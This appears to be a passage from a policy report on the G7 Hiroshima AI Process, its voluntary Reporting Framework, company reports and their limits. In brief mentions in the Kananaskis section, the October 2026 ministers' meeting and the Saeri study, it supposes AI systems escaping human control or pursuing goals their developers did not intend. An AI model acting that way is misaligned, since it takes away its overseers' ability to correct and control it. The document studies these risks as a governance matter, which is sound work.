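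The first version was meant for developers of advanced AI, although Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also filed a report. Version 2.0 is explicitly open to developers, deployers and providers, and the OECD particularly wants small and medium-sized businesses to take part. The organisations that pledged to use it include OpenAI, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando.

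Some of the Code's central actions, such as protecting model weights, have little relevance to a retailer that buys its model from another company. So as more deployers report, the total number of reports will become a less reliable measure of whether the leading developers are following the Code. The questions for each role should help readers distinguish deployers from developers.

The OECD also hopes to reduce duplicated paperwork. *Bridging frameworks*, a guest article on the OECD's blog, describes how the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the version 2.0 questions with the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions relate to requirements in the EU rules, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially. A company that complies with EU law can therefore reuse much of its evidence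 in a Hiroshima report, but the report is voluntary and public, and it does not replace compliance.

The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review, but the cut-off is now 15 January 2027. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a blog post of 23 November, 31 organisations reported between June and September. The Japanese ministry had counted 57 pledges at the launch, and the shortfall may be one reason for the extension. The review had not appeared by early December, but OECD staff have begun to publish early findings, including the post *Governing agentic AI*.

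### Canada, France and the shift toward adoption

Canada kept the process during its 2025 presidency but gave it a different purpose. At Kananaskis on 17 June, the leaders issued the statement "AI for Prosperity" and launched a roadmap to help businesses, especially smaller ones, adopt AI. Under the roadmap, the G7 planned to use the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process "to foster trust". Most of the Code deals with risk, but the leaders now presented it mainly as a way to make people more willing to use AI.

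Under Canada's presidency, the G7 ministers' Montréal declaration of 9 December 2025 recognised the Reporting Framework's role in "facilitating user trust" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. Canada also issued a toolkit for small businesses that deploy AI. It identifies three of the Code's actions as particularly hard for these businesses to apply, and suggests practical resources for each: assessing risks before use, watching for incidents afterwards, and working with technical standards.

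Before the Kananaskis summit, held under Canada's presidency, CAIDP welcomed the first company reports but urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, with bans on some uses and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control. The adoption roadmap took a different approach.

Japan's emphasis had changed as well. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, described AI as "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy" in a message to the Friends Group in March 2026 (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*).

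France took over the presidency in 2026 and began by combining both aims. The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and discussed safe AI, adoption for economic growth, the resilience of digital systems and the protection of young people online. They praised the revised Reporting Framework and welcomed the Action Plan and the Friends Group's expansion to developing countries, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026).

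By the autumn, risk was again prominent. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of talks with international counterparts about an organisation for AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 20 October, the G7 digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models, the most capable AI models. In a statement, the French chair covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The chair also called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and raised the option of a dedicated high-level group.

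Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the chair's statement treats the Hiroshima AI Process as a foundation for this work and lists the Reporting Framework among the existing efforts that the G7 could use. The process therefore remains relevant, but in a supporting role. Organisations report to the framework voluntarily and update their reports about once a year, so it is poorly suited to warning governments about an incident as it unfolds. The proposed group would coordinate between the G7's separate digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy channels, which the Hiroshima process does not do, but the ministers had not decided to create it.

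The focus did shift toward adoption, especially in 2025, but this shift was later challenged. On 9 November 2026 Canada's prime minister published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, which combined adoption and safety. Its signatories called for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

### A living document that has not changed

Takemi describes the Guiding Principles and the Code as "living documents", which the G7 could adapt as the technology developed. The G7 has not yet done so. The Japanese ministry's guide of June 2026 reproduces the same eleven actions, and the OECD's November post still refers readers to the original text.

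The questionnaire has changed instead. The Code has no separate action on agents, but the OECD could add questions about them without asking the G7 governments to renegotiate it. This is a practical way to keep up with the technology, but asking developers how they decide whether a system is safe enough to release cannot supply the common definition of "unreasonable risks" that the G7 left out in 2023.

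## Has the process changed what AI developers and governments do?

The best evidence on developers comes from the reports that organisations publish under the Reporting Framework. By 30 November 2026, more than 40 organisations, including most of the leading American developers, had published 60 reports. These describe many safety practices, but it is hard to tell which practices developers adopted because of the Code of Conduct. Among governments, Japan has made the most direct use of the Hiroshima texts.

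### Who has reported

Published counts of the first round differ because organisations kept joining. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names 19 organisations, whose reports came out by late April 2025. TELUS Digital of Canada became the 20th in May. Four more had reported by late November, and the Indian company Infosys became the 25th on 29 December. The total was still 25 on 1 May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now describes all 25 reports as the basis of its 2025 analysis, but that analysis covered only 20, and the other five appeared after it came out.

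The OECD lists 35 reports for 2026, 31 published on 2 October and four from November. About half came from organisations that had not reported before. Ten of the 35 organisations are French, compared with none in 2025, which probably reflects France's G7 presidency. No British or Italian organisation is on the list for either year, although the framework took shape under Italy's presidency.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in April 2025, and Amazon followed in October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again in 2026, and Google appears to have done so too. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not reported, although Meta and Mistral sat on the task force that helped design the framework, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. No Chinese developer has reported either.

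In the first round, all 13 companies that Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists as committed in February 2025 reported that year. Pledges have been a less reliable guide to participation in the second round. Of the more than 50 organisations that the OECD (2026) named in May as pledging to use version 2.0, only about 20 had reported by 30 November. More than a dozen of the 2026 reports came from organisations that had not pledged, so comparing total pledges with total reports understates the shortfall. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that had pledged but not reported, though they still have time to report before the next review.

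### What two studies found in the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, summarises the practices described in the first 20 reports and calls its results preliminary. Many organisations reported red-teaming and using AI tools to help with testing. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, and larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods.

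Other parts of the Code were less well covered. The OECD's summary of the study, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, says that most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar techniques. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Organisations also worked less with civil society than with governments and universities.

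Several participants said that writing the report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff. These benefits are modest, and the evidence for them is self-reported by organisations that chose to take part. The OECD did not compare participants with other developers or with their own conduct before 2023.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, took a more critical view in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026; HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people involved in the framework, and collected 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey may not represent the wider field. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but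 did not know it in detail.

The reports were hard to compare, and they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or pilot ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether the programmes worked. Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had ample staff to respond, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and linked to their own policy documents instead.

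Bogen and colleagues asked reporting organisations whether completing the questionnaire had helped change their internal policies. Their study includes the survey as an appendix but does not give the number that answered yes. It does describe benefits such as finding gaps and consolidating existing policies, which again suggests better organisation more than new safeguards.

### One question, three answers

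A question from the first version shows the difficulty. It required organisations to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in five paragraphs, and NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from the Japanese telecommunications group, in two sentences. The table adds their answers to two related questions.

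| Point | OpenAI, April 2025 | NTT, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Human and automated red-teaming | Red-teaming for language models that the public uses; functional and operational checks for systems that answer from an organisation's own documents |
| Who tests | Staff, a network of outside experts, the US and British AI safety institutes, and the independent labs METR and Apollo | Third parties for public language models; internal teams for the document-based systems |
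| Scale | For GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers speaking 45 languages | Not given |
| Levels of risk | "High" and "Critical" capability, each with required safeguards | Unacceptable, high and limited, according to use |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | Not at present |

OpenAI and NTT both bring in outsiders to test products meant for the public, but only OpenAI pays people who find flaws. OpenAI's risk levels rate what a model can do, whereas NTT's classify how a customer or employee will use a system. The difference makes sense, since NTT mostly builds on existing models, but it means that a "high" risk at one company has no equivalent at the other.

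The answers also omit the information a regulator or cautious customer would most want. OpenAI describes its testing of GPT-4o in detail but does not say whether it tests every model the same way. NTT does not identify its outside testers or report their findings, and neither company mentions a product that failed.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. That section may well be fuller than NTT's answer. But Anthropic can revise its website at any time, so the OECD's copy of the report does not preserve what the company said about testing in April 2025. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies answer within the questionnaire, even if they only paste in existing text.

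### Disclosure without verification

The most common criticism is that the Code is voluntary and nobody checks the reports. The OECD says it does not screen or verify submissions, and it warns on its list that the scheme's logo neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies compliance with the Code.

Supporters reply that disclosure has to come first, so that companies can learn from one another's reports and gradually settle on shared terms and evaluation methods that a later verification scheme could use. Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces the fragmentation of AI governance and that openness can help a company compete. But participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of reports because they thought it would penalise honesty and discourage others from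 joining.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. Openness gives a company an advantage only if customers can see that its practices are better than a rival's, which is a form of ranking. Bogen and colleagues noted that companies with strong practices get little credit when reports are hard to compare, and that companies with weak practices have reason to resist comparison.

Climate reporting offers some support for the view that disclosure comes first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unmitigated?* how companies began by publishing emissions data in inconsistent formats, then adopted a common framework, parts of which later became mandatory. They place AI reporting at the start of the same path and call the Hiroshima framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". But the change in conduct they cite came from a legal duty. After Britain required listed companies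 to disclose their emissions every year, those companies' emissions fell by roughly 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. This suggests that the Hiroshima reports may help bring about an effective rule while having little effect themselves.

As a step short of compulsion, Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations state which parts of their reports an outsider has audited, when, and with what result. They also proposed that governments and large buyers take good reports into account when awarding contracts. Either measure would give companies a stronger reason to report carefully.

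### Risks and the measures that address them

In the first version of the reporting framework, organisations classified risks in one section and described safeguards in the next, but did not have to say which safeguard addressed which risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies should match each safeguard to the risk it addresses, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether a company is managing its most important risks.

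They examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out developers not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, readers of a long list of safeguards could easily miss that none of them deals with a particular danger.

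Version 2.0 addresses part of this criticism by having organisations report specifically on AI agents. The OECD found that 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model. These figures are still self-reported, and identifying risks does not by itself protect against them.

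### One code and several legal systems

Critics can also argue that the G7 members agreed on a text by leaving their real disagreements unresolved. The Code is compatible with a comprehensive law in the EU and with guidance elsewhere, so a government can endorse it without changing its approach.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa see this flexibility as the Code's main use. They compared AI regulation across the G7 and found that national frameworks were highly interoperable with the Code. In their view, the members could build on this overlap with a common vocabulary, harmonised standards for the life cycle of AI systems, and ways for people to seek redress for harm. Most companies developing advanced AI worldwide are based in G7 countries, so compatible rules there would spare many of them from complying with the same requirement several times.

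The overlap does not by itself show that the Code influenced national policies. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also write that the Code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies" in the member countries. If its drafters took much of the text from those policies, the two would match even if the Code had changed nothing. The proposals for a common vocabulary and harmonised standards also show how much the Code leaves to be done.

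In the company reports, EU law seems to have had at least as much influence as the Code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that organisations in the first round emphasised EU legislation as a source for their approach to AI governance. The Japanese company NTT, for example, based its definitions of risk on the EU AI Act and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and listed the Code as one of several texts with which it aligned its governance. On its website, NTT says that it has adopted internationally used approaches to risk, "starting with the Hiroshima AI Process". It also joined the OECD task force that designed the reporting framework, according to one of its managers in a University of Tokyo handbook (2026). NTT is therefore more committed to the process than most companies, but it still relied on other texts as well as the Code.

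### A club of rich democracies

Seven wealthy countries and the EU wrote the Code, and others could join only after it was finished. Habuka and Socol de la Osa defend the small membership, arguing that democracies can agree on a text that includes human rights and the rule of law more easily than bodies that include authoritarian states. The G7's response to the limited membership is the Friends Group, which gives supporting countries a place in the meetings, though they had no part in drafting the original text.

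Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 Friends Group countries could not use the Reporting Framework, because it was open only to those based in countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation. The 13 included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand, Viet Nam and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 were EU members, whose organisations may have qualified through the EU. None of the 60 reports published by 30 November 2026 came from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

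### The Code beside other instruments

Other international texts on AI from the same period differ mainly in whom they address and whether anyone can enforce them.

| Instrument | Addressed to | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct and reports | Organisations that develop advanced AI; since 2026 the reports explicitly cover deployers too | Eleven actions; public answers from those that report | None |
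| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Measures and evidence that support compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a binding law |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 countries and regions, including China | Political agreement on risks and principles | None |
| Council of Europe AI treaty, May 2024 | States that become parties | Risk assessment, transparency, remedies for violations of rights | Binds the parties |

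For a developer, the most useful comparison is with the EU code. A company that signs the EU code still has to comply with the AI Act behind it, while a company can ignore the Hiroshima Code without legal consequence. The advantage of the Hiroshima reports, which the OECD's guest authors stress, is that they are public, whereas much of the technical documentation under the AI Act goes to regulators. Researchers, customers and governments outside the EU can read a Hiroshima report, though they cannot require a company to produce one.

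Britain hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, and a second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. China signed the declaration but is not part of the Hiroshima process. However, the declaration contains no detailed list of actions for companies. Developers have since published more of their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test and restrict increasingly capable models. The number more than doubled in 2025, when reporting under the Hiroshima framework began. The timing does not show that the Hiroshima framework caused the increase, because EU law and the commitments developers made at the AI summits also encouraged them to adopt such frameworks.

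### National policy

Japan is the clearest case of the process influencing a government. In April 2024, four months after the G7 endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, several Japanese ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which include the Hiroshima principles in the part on advanced AI systems. Like the principles, the Guidelines are not binding, but Japanese companies use them for AI of all kinds. NTT's risk definitions are an example of an international text influencing national guidance and then a company's internal checks, though the EU AI Act also shaped those definitions.

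Japan also set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute says it was set up following both the Hiroshima AI Process and the British summit, so its creation cannot be attributed to either alone.

Outside Japan, the main AI policies in the G7 were already under way when the leaders met in Hiroshima. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, Canada had proposed its AI bill in 2022, and the American standards agency NIST had published its AI risk framework in January 2023. The process may have influenced later details of these policies, but it did not set their direction. Its influence was greatest in Japan, where the government preferred guidance to a comprehensive law and could adopt the principles with little change.
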